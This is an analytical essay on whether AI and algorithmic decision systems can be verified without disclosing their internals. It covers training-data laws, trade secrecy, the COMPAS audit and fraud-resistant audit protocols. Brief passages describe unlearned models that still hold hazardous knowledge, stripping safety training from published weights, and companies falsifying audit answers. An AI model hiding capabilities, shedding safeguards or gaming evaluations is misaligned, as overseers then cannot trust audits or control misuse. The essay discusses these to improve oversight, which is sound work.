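Nobody can yet give a complete account of how a large model works. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, December 2026) reports that Anthropic's team has shifted from seeking one to safety work likely to be useful within 18 months. Translating internal activity into text has been more successful than attempts at a full account. Anthropic already uses monitors based on such tools, but Lindsey does not consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) describes a similar change by Google DeepMind's team.

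Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which is one reason for Anthropic's shift. Auditors may therefore learn less from the text these models produce, which strengthens the case for access to weights. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, is more hopeful about what examining the weights can reveal. He believes that researchers can now understand most individual neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he calls this a working hypothesis.

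Researchers also disagree about how much a clean result shows. Casper and colleagues think internal inspection can provide evidence that a fault is absent. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026) quotes Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, who expects interpretability to be able to demonstrate misalignment, "but failure to do so tells us little." The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, is looking for a method that would make clean results more informative. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) explains that the center hopes to estimate from a model's internal workings how often rare, catastrophic behaviour would occur, without observing a single example, though this is still a research plan.

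### Three fallacies about data disclosure

Actual transparency laws require much less than the lender's hypothetical publication. California's AB 2013, for example, requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) identify three fallacies in such policies, each of which overlooks a gap between disclosure and what it is meant to achieve.

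The *specification gap* is the gap between a law's goal and the information it requires. AB 2013 requires developers to state whether their data include personal information, but this does not tell a person whether the data include her own records. She would need what Shen and colleagues call membership access, which lets her submit a document and learn whether it is in the dataset.

The *enforcement gap* is the gap between requiring disclosures and being able to ensure that they are accurate. Outsiders can learn little about training data by questioning the finished model. It may have memorised a text that it never reproduces, and its answers cannot show whether people consented to the use of their data. Even publishing the full dataset solves only part of the problem. Statistical tests can help show that a model was trained on the published records, because a model tends to predict its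 training records better than similar records it has not seen. Showing that the company published *all* the records it used is much harder, because if the lender left out a batch of old loans, an outsider would not know what to test for.

The *impact gap* is the gap between disclosing information and changing what developers do or what the public understands. Shen and colleagues cite research by Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider, who argue that most people neither understand mandatory disclosures nor find them useful. A lender that published everything would close the specification gap but not the impact gap.

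### Why disclosure may be unnecessary

The other half of Kroll and colleagues' argument threatens premise 2. Programmers can sometimes prove an invariant, a fact about a program that holds for every possible input. The lender might prove that its program never uses an applicant's recorded sex in a decision. Such a proof covers all 10<sup>40</sup> applications without testing any of them.

Kroll and colleagues mainly want to prove what they call procedural regularity, which means that the lender applied the same rule to everyone, fixed the rule before it knew who would apply, and can reproduce each decision. If the rule involves chance, nobody with an interest in the result may control the random choices.

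However, an ordinary proof about a program does not remove the need for disclosure, because whoever checks the proof usually needs the program too. Kroll and colleagues describe two ways to avoid disclosing the program publicly. The first, which corresponds to the weak version of the separation claim, is for a trusted body to check the proof in confidence, with cryptography to guarantee that the lender runs the version the body checked. The second, which corresponds to the middle version, uses zero-knowledge proofs and cryptographic commitments (which fix a program without revealing it) and can hide the program even from the auditor.

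Both approaches work best if the lender designs its system for them from the start. They also require someone to state precisely the property being checked, and the law is often vague. A rule against using an applicant's recorded sex is easy to formalise, but a model can satisfy it and still infer sex from other information. A general duty not to discriminate is much harder to express as a property of a program. Procedural regularity is also limited, since a lender can apply a bad rule consistently.

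Another obstacle when Kroll and colleagues wrote was that fully verifying a program took expensive specialist work. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* now lists research showing that language models make formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale. This helps most with conventional code, such as the program that passes applications to the model and records its decisions, but a proof about that code does not explain the model's weights.

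### What open files can reveal

The best reason to value disclosure, even where other methods of verification exist, is that those methods require someone to name the property to be checked in advance. A proof that the approval gap is under four points cannot reveal a harmful rule that nobody thought to ask about. The defence expert in New York found the hidden function in the DNA program by reading its code rather than testing for it. X's release revealed bonuses for new authors, and Antipov writes that some of the published parameters explain the feed's oddities better than years of guessing by marketers.

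Open weights can also reveal that a fix is superficial. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, so someone who only questioned such a model might conclude that the knowledge was gone. Inspecting neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in other modified models.

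Publication lets many people with different interests look for such faults. Heartbleed shows that they may not look carefully or soon, although outside researchers did eventually find it. Searching has also become easier. Anthropic has launched a service that checks open-source software for vulnerabilities at the maintainers' request, so careful review no longer depends entirely on scarce expert time.

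Public disclosure may also deter misconduct. If the lender misdescribes its training data to a regulator in confidence, perhaps no one who reads the description will know it is false. If it publishes the same description, former employees and data suppliers can recognise the lie. Shen and colleagues suggest that complaints from such people may be needed to prompt checks on disclosures that outsiders cannot verify from the model. This argument rests on incentives rather than measured effects, and it depends on someone being willing to investigate. The deterrent is also weaker if the lender can publish one model and use another, because critics would then be studying the wrong model.

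## What disclosure costs and which claims of secrecy hold

The lender would lose something by publishing its files, even if outsiders learned little from them. If premise 3 is right that disclosure forfeits proprietary protection, the lender would lose all of that protection. How much it would actually lose depends on what trade secret law covers and on what rivals, thieves and loan applicants could do with each kind of material.

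### What counts as a trade secret

The EU's Trade Secrets Directive of 2016 sets three conditions for information to count as a trade secret. It must be secret, meaning that people who normally work with that kind of information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And whoever lawfully controls it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. The definition comes almost word for word from TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property. A particular combination of well-known parts can qualify, so a lender that runs standard software on familiar kinds of data may still have a trade secret.

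US federal law is similar. Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, information is a trade secret only if its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret and it derives independent economic value from not being generally known. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* (2026) summarises California's definition similarly.

Kilic (2024) explains in *Into Uncharted Waters* that US law treats trade secrets as intellectual property, while European law gives their holders no exclusive right and mainly forbids dishonest ways of obtaining them. Under both systems, a rival may use a secret it discovers independently or works out by studying a product it lawfully bought.

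These definitions cover less than companies tend to claim. A memo showing that the lender ignored a disparity could embarrass it in court, but a rival would gain little from reading it. Kilic argues that companies can now easily claim trade secrecy over data, code and algorithms, and that their opponents struggle to dispute these claims, because trade secret law lacks the defined limits and exceptions of patent and copyright law.

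### Publication and confidential disclosure

Because secrecy is a condition of protection, publication ends the protection permanently, even if the file is later deleted. People who learned the secret from the publication do nothing wrong by using it. The US Supreme Court stated in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that an owner who reveals a secret to people with no duty to keep it loses the property right in it. The case concerned pesticide data that a company had submitted to a federal agency.

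The weak version of the separation claim relies on disclosure to someone with a duty of confidentiality, and the law supports it. Companies routinely share trade secrets with employees and suppliers, and a confidentiality agreement is one of the reasonable steps the law requires to protect a secret. TRIPS also requires governments to protect certain unpublished test data that makers of medicines and farm chemicals must submit. Premise 3 therefore holds for publication but not for all disclosure.

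A breach of that duty can still be hard to prove. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI over confidential information that its former employees had allegedly taken with them. According to Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI*, the judge dismissed the case without leave to amend because xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used the information. An auditor adds to the risk of a leak, but a company already faces that risk whenever an engineer leaves.

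### Why AI companies prefer secrecy to patents

A patent lasts up to 20 years and is enforceable even against someone who invents the same thing independently. In return, the patent office publishes a description that would let a skilled reader reproduce the invention. This trade is often a bad one for AI companies, and they cannot always get a patent. The US Supreme Court held in *Alice v. CLS Bank* (2014) that running an abstract idea on a computer does not make it patentable. In *Recentive Analytics v. Fox* (2025), a federal appeals court rejected patents that only applied generic machine learning to a new kind of data. The lender's model is probably unpatentable under that ruling.

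Patents are also poorly suited to these assets. They cover inventions, but much of the lender's advantage lies in its loan records and its model's learned numbers. If a rival used a patented training method on its own servers, the patent holder would have trouble finding out. *Beyond the "Black Box"* (Tschider, 2021) concludes that secrecy is the natural fit for AI because other protection is often unavailable and even a model's creators cannot easily explain how it works.

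### What a rival would gain

Large developers have a lot of money at stake. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, and that only a minority of this went to the final training runs of models it released. Much of the rest went to experiments. A rival that copied the weights would get the product of a final run, while one that read the development records would learn which experiments had failed and could skip them when building its next model. A two-page summary of the training data would reveal neither the weights nor the failed experiments.

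The lender, by contrast, can hardly argue that it needs secrecy to recover the cost of collecting its repayment records, because it got them by lending. Cofone and Strandburg (2026) point out in *Algorithmic opacity as a principal-agent problem* that companies often collect the data behind a decision system this way, as a by-product of their business. The records are still well worth hiding, because a newcomer could not obtain them at any reasonable price.

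Trade secrets usually last only until rivals take the product apart or reach the same idea themselves, and the time this takes roughly reflects how much the innovation cost. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this limit often doesn't apply to decision systems. Each applicant sees only one decision, so outsiders can't collect enough of them to reconstruct the model, and they can't build an equivalent without the data. The secret may therefore last longer than the original investment would justify.

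Some systems don't need proprietary protection. When a government agency commissions custom software, the contract price already covers the research, and an agency that builds its own tool has no competitors. New York's medical examiner built its own DNA program, and in 2016 a judge rejected its claim to secrecy.

### Copying through ordinary access

Keeping a model's internals secret also fails to stop copying by distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the answers of another company's model. In February 2026, Anthropic reported in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* that three Chinese developers had collected more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 accounts that it called fraudulent. It attributed over 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and over 150,000 to DeepSeek. OpenAI complained about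 DeepSeek to a US congressional committee the same month. These are companies' accounts of their rivals, and outsiders cannot check the attribution, but the volumes show how much a determined customer can collect.

Customers can occasionally obtain part of a model itself. In 2024 Nicholas Carlini and co-authors recovered one complete layer of two small OpenAI models for under $20 in access fees. They estimated that recovering the same layer of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, would cost under $2,000. One layer is far from a working copy, but OpenAI had meant to keep it secret.

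An auditor who put 10,000 test questions to a chatbot would collect less than 1/1,600 as many exchanges as Anthropic counted. If the company already sells those answers to the public, the audit adds almost nothing to what rivals can learn. This comparison does not apply to development records, or to an auditor who receives the weights, since distillation yields only an imitation of the model.

It also works less well for the lender, which does not sell its model's answers. A rival cannot easily submit thousands of loan applications, so an auditor who did would have results that rivals lack. The lender can reasonably ask the auditor to keep the individual results confidential and publish only the totals.

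### Security costs

Someone who steals a model's weights gets everything that publication would have given them, and the thief may be an insider. In January 2026 a US jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and of stealing thousands of pages of trade secrets about the company's AI computing systems. A 2024 RAND Corporation report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, identified 38 distinct ways attackers might obtain weights. Somebody has to guard every additional copy, including any held by an auditor.

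Copies of powerful models can also endanger people other than the owner. A company that runs a model on its own servers can refuse dangerous requests, watch for misuse and withdraw the model if something goes wrong. It loses these controls over a copy that someone else holds. In 2023 researchers spent less than $200 to remove the safety training from Llama 2-Chat 70B, whose weights Meta had published. A regulator therefore has a reason to keep the weights of a dangerous model confidential, whatever the owner wants.

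A credit model poses no comparable danger, but publishing it would help fraudsters. An auditor with internal access can search for inputs on which the model fails, and a criminal could use the same searches on a published model to find a false application that it approves. Publishing the loan records would also expose borrowers' private information.

Disclosure can also make a test less reliable. If an auditor's questions become public, they may end up in a model's training data, and the model may then pass without the ability the questions were meant to measure. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and co-authors wrote about a thousand new school mathematics problems to match a popular public test. The accuracy of some models fell by up to 8 per cent on the new problems, although the leading models showed little sign of having memorised the old ones. The lender could similarly adjust its model to a published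 audit set, so the auditor also has a reason to keep that set secret.

### Adapting to a published rule

People who know the rule a company uses to judge them can change their behaviour to suit it. Companies and agencies often give this as a reason for secrecy. New York City's school officials, for example, have cited it to justify withholding information from parents about the lottery that assigns children to schools.

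Cofone and Strandburg reserve the word *gaming* for changes that make people look more eligible than they are. They argue that disclosure creates a serious risk of gaming only if four conditions hold:

1. The system relies on an imperfect stand-in, or proxy, for what the decision-maker really wants to know.
2. The disclosed information concerns something that people can change.
3. Changing it costs them less than they gain.
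4. The change improves their score without improving their real eligibility or correcting an error.

Suppose a charity wants to hire people devoted to community service and uses past volunteering as its proxy. Anyone can complete a single ten-hour stint in a weekend, but few people without that devotion would volunteer ten hours a week for five years, or about 2,600 hours. The stricter proxy is both more accurate and harder to game, and Cofone and Strandburg think accuracy and resistance to gaming usually go together.

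Most of the lender's criteria fail at least one condition. An applicant cannot change her past repayments, and if she starts paying her bills on time because the lender rewards it, she becomes a better borrower. She could lie about her income, but the lender can ask for payslips. Applicants could game the model if it gave weight to something trivial, such as the time of day people apply. X's published ranking rule has this weakness. Anyone who knows how heavily it rewards copied links can ask followers to copy a post's link, which does not make the post any better.

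Some accurate proxies, however, stop working once the people they identify learn about them. Cofone and Strandburg give the example of a gang's secret meeting place. Police can identify members by watching who goes in, but only until the gang learns it is being watched and moves. The lender's fraud checks may work the same way if they look for an address or phone number that a fraud ring reuses. The lender therefore has a much better claim to secrecy for those checks than for its credit criteria.

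### Whose interests secrecy serves

The harms discussed so far fall on society as well as on the company. Cofone and Strandburg's main argument is that the company cannot be trusted to weigh them, because it gains from secrecy in ways that society does not. They describe this as a principal-agent problem, because whoever designs or uses the decision system (the agent) acts for the public (the principal), which cannot fully observe what the agent does.

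The problem first occurs when the lender designs its model. The lender pays for any improvement, while the applicants it wrongly refuses bear most of the harm from its errors. The lender therefore has reason to fix the errors it notices, such as loans that default, and to neglect the creditworthy people it turned away. The problem occurs again when someone asks for disclosure. The lender would bear the harm, including lawsuits and bad publicity, but the public would get most of the benefit. A company in this position will tend to overstate the dangers of gaming and copying, even if nobody there is acting in bad faith.

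Cofone and Strandburg argue that a private lender can be the public's agent even though its managers answer to shareholders. Anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws give it public duties, and outsiders cannot see how well it carries them out. Even if a lender owes the public nothing beyond obeying the law, its gain from secrecy differs from society's, which is enough to make its own assessment of the harm from disclosure unreliable.

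### A test based on errors

Cofone and Strandburg propose looking first at a system's error profile to tell honest claims of secrecy from self-serving ones. The profile shows how often the system makes each kind of mistake and for whom. The mistakes are false positives, which give someone a benefit they should not have had, such as a loan they will not repay, and false negatives, which deny a benefit to someone who should have had it.

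The case for trade secrecy is strongest when a system makes few errors of either kind in any group, because its designer has probably done the job properly and may have invested a lot. If a system makes many errors of both kinds, there is little of value to protect, and the designer needs to explain why anyone should use it. Between these extremes, a system that makes far more errors of one kind than the other needs a justification. Society may want such an imbalance, as when criminal courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Differences in error rates between groups are the most suspicious pattern, because the people who suffer from the errors may lack the influence to get them corrected.

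An overall accuracy figure can hide such differences between groups. A system that is 90 per cent accurate overall might be 97 per cent accurate for one group and 65 per cent accurate for another, if the second group makes up about 22 per cent of the total.

The lender's approval rates of 62 per cent for men and 58 per cent for women can hide a problem too. Suppose that 600 of every 1,000 applicants of each sex would repay, and that the model sorts them as follows:

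| Outcome per 1,000 applicants | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, would repay | 560 | 540 |
| Approved, would default (false positive) | 60 | 40 |
| Refused, would have repaid (false negative) | 40 | 60 |
| Refused, would have defaulted | 340 | 360 |

The approval gap is four points, as the lender states, and the model is wrong about 100 people in each group. But it refuses 10 per cent of the women who would have repaid, compared with 6.7 per cent of the men. It also approves 10 per cent of the women who would default, compared with 15 per cent of the men. Cofone and Strandburg call this pattern disparate asymmetry and regard it as a strong sign of a principal-agent problem. They would presume in favour of further disclosure unless the lender could justify the pattern.

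The presumption has to be rebuttable, because unequal error rates can have an innocent cause. Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that an imperfect model cannot have the same rates of both kinds of error in two groups if the groups repay at different rates overall and the loans it approves are equally likely to be repaid in both. The lender in the example cannot use this defence, because men and women there repay equally often, but a real lender often could.

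False negatives are also hard to count, because a lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid. It could estimate the number by lending to a random sample of applicants just below its threshold, or by checking how refused applicants repaid other lenders. Cofone and Strandburg accept approximate figures if the company also discloses how it got them. They consider having no figures for an important decision system a failing in itself. Approval rates by group are available even without an estimate of false negatives.

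A harder problem is that the lender calculates its own error profile. The edit problem applies to these numbers too, and a lender with something to hide has the most reason to make them look better. Someone other than the lender therefore has to verify the best argument for secrecy, that the model is accurate for everyone.

### Disclosure in stages

Cofone and Strandburg want companies to publish error profiles and outcomes by group as a matter of routine, and to reveal more only if those figures raise questions. Later stages might include a general description of the method, facts about the training data, code with the sensitive parts removed, and plans for monitoring the model. Material that is too sensitive for the public can go to an auditor, an expert agency or a court. For the lender, a scheme of this kind might look as follows:

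| Material | Main cost of publishing it | Suitable audience |
|---|---|---|
| Approval and error rates by group | Rivals may court good borrowers whom the lender refuses | Public |
| Intended uses, limits and monitoring plans | Very little | Public |
| Sources and coverage of the training data | Little, if in summary | Public |
| Main reasons for a refusal | Some gaming, if the criteria are weak | The applicant |
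| Loan records | Loss of an asset that rivals cannot replace; exposure of borrowers | Auditor or regulator, in confidence |
| Weights and full code | Copying and fraud | Auditor or regulator, in confidence, if earlier stages leave doubts |
| Fraud checks | Criminals change their methods | Auditor or regulator, in confidence |

The cost in the first row is real, but a regulator has no reason to prevent it. If published figures lead a rival to lend to creditworthy women whom this lender turns away, the women get loans, and the rival has learned where the lender's model fails but not how it works.

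Cofone and Strandburg concede that confidential audiences create their own principal-agent problems, since an auditor may serve whoever pays it. They support their proposal with examples and reasoning about incentives, but do not test it on real companies.

EU law already prevents companies from deciding alone what to keep secret. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer who was refused a mobile phone contract because of an automated credit check. It held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the system had used their data. If the company believes this would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the customer's interests against the company's.

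### xAI's challenge to California's law

The most prominent test of a secrecy claim over AI training data is xAI's lawsuit against AB 2013, California's law on training-data summaries. The court order quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) lists the law's twelve topics for these summaries. They include the sources or owners of the datasets, the number of data points (general ranges are enough), whether the developer bought or licensed the data, and any cleaning the developer did.

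xAI sued on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its claim that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public." The company argued that forcing it to reveal trade secrets without compensation was an unconstitutional taking of property, that the law compelled it to speak in breach of the First Amendment, and that the law was too vague.

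The next day xAI published its own short summary, which it said revealed no trade secrets. Hattingh notes in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI that Anthropic and OpenAI had also published summaries. This suggests that developers can disclose something about their data without unacceptable harm to their business, though it does not show that any of the summaries is as detailed as the law requires.

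On 4 March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to suspend the law while the case continues. He accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but found that xAI had not shown that its own were. According to PPC Land, xAI conceded in its complaint that many AI companies' datasets overlap, and did not allege that its own were unique or unusually large, or that its cleaning methods were distinctive. A plaintiff has to identify a secret precisely enough to separate it from what people in the field already know. xAI can still try to do so, and courts can receive such details in confidence.

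xAI came closer on free speech. The judge treated the summaries as commercial speech, because they inform people who are choosing between AI products. The state must therefore show that the law directly advances a substantial public interest and goes no further than necessary. He found it hard to believe that no consumer could make use of the information, but he saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win on this point, and said that evidence might show the summaries to be of limited use. Shen and colleagues' criticisms of the law, which they made in the hope of better disclosure, could end up helping xAI to argue against it.

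The company appealed, calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom", as Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, reports. California replied that the law serves an important public interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) describes the brief it filed in July in support of greater transparency. xAI pressed its case before the appeals court again on 18 November, and the court had published no decision by 28 November, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

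A victory for xAI on free speech would not necessarily protect companies from auditors. Judge Bernal distinguished laws that make a company address the public directly, as AB 2013 does, from laws that make it report to the government. A state that lost this case could still try to require the same information, or much more detail, in a confidential report to a regulator.

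## Testing a system from outside, without seeing its internals

Black-box auditing is the oldest challenge to premise 2, that verification requires disclosing technical internals. Civil rights investigators in the United States have long sent pairs of testers, alike except for race, to ask the same landlord about the same flat. They can show that the landlord treats the testers differently without knowing how he decides. An auditor can similarly test the lender's model by submitting applications and recording the decisions.

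### Measuring the approval gap

To check the lender's claim that its demographic parity gap is at most four points, the auditor draws separate random samples of male and female applicants, submits their applications and subtracts one approval rate from the other.

Suppose the model approves 310 of 500 men and 290 of 500 women. The rates are 62 and 58 per cent, so the measured gap is four points, but another sample of the same size would probably give a different figure. If *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two approval rates and *n* is the number of applicants in each group, the 95 per cent margin of error is

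1.96 × √[(*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)) / *n*]

With 500 applicants per group and rates near one half, the margin is about 6 points. The true gap could plausibly be anything from 2 points in favour of women to 10 points in favour of men, so the regulator learns very little from the audit. Halving the margin takes four times as many applications. With 10,000 per group, the margin falls to about 1.4 points and the plausible range is 2.6 to 5.4, which still does not settle whether the gap is under four. The measured gap would have to be below about 2.6 points for the whole range to support the lender's claim.

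Casper and colleagues object that no finite number of queries can prove that a fault is absent. This objection is weaker for the approval gap, which is an average, because a random sample can estimate an average without covering every possible application.

But the formula accounts only for chance and assumes the sample resembles the lender's real applicants. *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness* (2025) found that a company that chooses the sample can make it look both representative and fair even when the full data fail the fairness test. It advises auditors to pick the sample themselves and to keep the right to ask for more data. Larger samples also make this kind of manipulation harder.

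The auditor must also choose a test that fits the claim being checked. Submitting the same application twice, once as a man and once as a woman, shows whether the applicant's recorded sex changes the model's decision. A model that never receives this information would pass, but it could still approve far fewer women because of differences in income or employment history.

### The COMPAS dispute

The best-known outside audit was done with even less than black-box access. COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a criminal defendant is to reoffend, and some US courts use it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica investigated whether COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Northpointe, which sold the program, gave ProPublica the basics of the formula but withheld the calculations, which it called proprietary. The reporters could not run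 the program either.

They used public records instead, as ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains. Florida's open-records law let them obtain the scores of everyone whom Broward County had assessed in 2013 and 2014. They matched people scored before trial to court and jail records by name and date of birth, then looked for new arrests within two years. The matching was imperfect, with errors in 3.75 per cent of a random sample of 400 cases. For defendants with two years of follow-up, the results were:

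| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share rated medium or high risk among those who did not reoffend | 805 of 1,795 (45%) | 349 of 1,488 (23%) |
| Share rated low risk among those who reoffended | 532 of 1,901 (28%) | 461 of 966 (48%) |
| Share who reoffended among those rated medium or high risk | 1,369 of 2,174 (63%) | 505 of 854 (59%) |

ProPublica relied on the first two rows. The 21-point difference in the first row has a margin of error of about 3 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. Northpointe's *Response to ProPublica* analysed the same data and rejected the conclusion of racial bias. It defended COMPAS on the grounds of predictive parity (the third row), which means that people rated higher-risk had a similar chance of reoffending in both groups. These measures conflict when groups reoffend at different rates, and seeing the formula would not have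 shown which measure to prefer.

ProPublica also tested whether race helped to explain the scores. After adjusting for age, sex, criminal history and later reoffending, it found that black defendants were 45 per cent more likely to get a higher score. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *The Age of Secrecy and Unfairness in Recidivism Prediction*, argued that this finding rested on a wrong guess about the formula, and that the mistake went unchecked because the formula was secret.

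Northpointe's guide for practitioners gave an equation in which the score falls by the same amount for every extra year of age. According to the guide, only the defendant's current age and age at first arrest can lower a score. Someone with no record before the current arrest should therefore have roughly the lowest possible score for their age. If the equation were right, the lowest scores at each age would lie on a straight line. Rudin and colleagues instead found that the lowest raw scores fell by about 0.056 a year up to age 33, but by only 0.021 a year after 50.

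ProPublica's model sorted defendants into three broad age bands. Black defendants in the county tended to be younger, so an error in modeling age could look like an effect of race. After Rudin and colleagues subtracted their own estimate of the age effect, adding race barely improved their predictions of what remained of the score. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history. But they had none of the 22 questionnaire answers about work, education and drug use that feed into the scores, and they acknowledged that only the program's designers could verify their hypotheses.

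Northpointe answered that the equation was an informal description and that agencies using COMPAS already had full access to its scoring rules. In a rejoinder, *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (2020), Rudin and colleagues pointed out that defendants did not have this access. They also said they had found the flaws in ProPublica's analysis only because ProPublica had published its data and code. The same openness helped Barenstein (2019) discover that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year data, as reported in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*. This error inflates the overall reoffending rate but hardly affects the first row of the table, which counts only people who did not reoffend.

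Outsiders measured the difference in error rates without seeing any of Northpointe's internals, and Northpointe disputed what the difference meant, not whether it existed. Premise 2 is therefore false for claims about outcomes. It is more plausible for claims about what causes a score, which outsiders could not settle with only the public data.

Running a program is enough to answer some questions about what caused its output. A parole board denied Glenn Rodríguez parole after someone entered wrong information on his COMPAS form, and he could not show that the mistake had affected his score. Anyone with black-box access could have tested this by entering the corrected answer and comparing the two scores, though Rudin and colleagues take his case as a reason to publish the scoring method.

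### How few false answers it takes

Unlike many auditors, ProPublica tested scores that Broward County had issued before the reporters asked for them, so nobody could have adjusted them to pass the test. A company that knows which questions come from an auditor can answer those questions differently.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues, 2026) cites a case Reuters reported in 2025, in which Meta monitored the search terms Japanese regulators used to look for scam advertisements in its public ad library. Meta then ran the same searches repeatedly and deleted the advertisements that came up, which made its platform look cleaner than it was.

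A lender would need to change very few answers. On an audit set of 200 men and 200 women, each changed answer moves one group's approval rate by half a point, so two changed answers move the measured gap by one point. If the true gap on this set were six points, four false answers would bring it down to the four that the lender claims. In general, the lender must change at least

(true gap − permitted gap) × size of the smaller group

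answers, rounded up. An unbalanced set makes cheating easier still. With 360 men and 40 women, one changed answer about a woman moves the gap by 2.5 points.

A larger audit set reduces sampling error, but hiding a disparity still requires falsifying the same share of answers. If half the applicants are women, hiding two percentage points of a gap between women and men takes 4 false answers among 400 applicants and 200 among 20,000, which is 1 per cent in both cases.

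The auditor can set a trap by including some applications for which it already knows the model's real decision, perhaps because it has submitted them before as an ordinary customer. Godinot and colleagues call these applications canaries. If the lender falsifies *m* of *n* answers, the auditor has *k* canaries, and *q* is the chance that the lender fails to recognise a canary, then the probability of catching the lender is

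1 − (1 − *q* × *m*/*n*)<sup>*k*</sup>

With 4 false answers out of 400, five canaries and *q* = 0.8, this is 1 − 0.992<sup>5</sup>, or about 4 per cent. Fifty canaries would raise it to 33 per cent, but the auditor would need to know in advance the real decision for an eighth of the audit set.

### Hiding the questions

Godinot and colleagues propose an "oblivious" audit, in which the owner answers many questions without learning which of them count. For the lender it would work like this:

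1. The auditor and the lender agree on a large set of applications, say 2,000, that resembles the lender's real applicants.
2. The lender runs its model on all of them and stores the decisions in a table. It sends the auditor a cryptographic digest that fixes the table's contents without revealing them.
3. The auditor secretly chooses 400 of the applications at random and adds a few canaries.
4. For each application it has chosen, the auditor sends the lender an encrypted list with a 1 in the position it wants and a 0 in every other position. The lender combines the list with its table, without being able to decrypt the list, and returns the encrypted result.
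5. The auditor decrypts the result, which contains only the decision it asked for. When it has all the decisions, it calculates the gap and checks the canaries.

Steps 4 and 5 use a technique called private information retrieval. It is fast enough for practical use, since retrieving one answer from a one-gigabyte table takes about a tenth of a second, and a table of 2,000 yes-or-no decisions is far smaller. The auditor sees no more decisions than in an ordinary audit, so the lender reveals nothing extra about its model.

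The lender can no longer falsify just the 400 answers that matter. It has to reduce the gap across all 2,000, and reduce it further than the rule requires, because the auditor's random selection might happen to show a larger gap than the full set. Godinot and colleagues calculated the effect for several real datasets, in each case for a company trying to hide half of its gap from an auditor with 50 canaries:

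| Data and groups compared | True gap | False answers, ordinary audit | False answers, oblivious audit | Chance of detection, ordinary | Chance of detection, oblivious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 points | 39 of 1,389 | 156 of 2,778 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, sex | 14.8 points | 20 of 1,389 | 79 of 2,778 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit card default, sex | 2.8 points | 38 of 6,750 | 152 of 13,500 | 20% | 36% |
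| Hate speech, language | 0.8 points | 7 of 18,225 | 26 of 36,450 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

The benefit depends on how cautious the company is. In the first row, the company gives four times as many false answers in a set twice as large, so the share of false answers doubles from 2.8 to 5.6 per cent. This is because the company in the calculation cautiously erases the whole gap instead of half. A bolder company could change about 78 answers, again 2.8 per cent, and run the same risk from the canaries as in an ordinary audit, but it would then have a roughly even chance of failing the fairness test. The protocol therefore makes cheating riskier either way but does not prevent it, and small gaps like the one in the credit card data remain hard to police.

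Godinot and colleagues describe the protocol as a proof of concept. The lender still knows the full set of 2,000 applications, and if these differ from the applications it really receives, passing the audit is weak evidence of how it treats real applicants. The auditor must also be honest. *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) considers companies that act through a colluding auditor, and such an auditor could tell the lender which questions it had chosen.

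### Comparing the answers with independent data

An auditor who knows something about the correct answers can also use that knowledge to spot false ones. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the auditor collect its own cases with known outcomes, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid them. The auditor then checks whether the company's answers show a small enough gap between groups and whether they are about as accurate as a good model's would be. Falsifying decisions to close a gap often makes them less accurate, so an unusual number of errors suggests manipulation.

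The auditor has to keep its data private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a company which knows the auditor's data and error limit can always pass both checks if some set of answers satisfies both. An auditor that relies on a well-known public dataset therefore gets no protection from this method.

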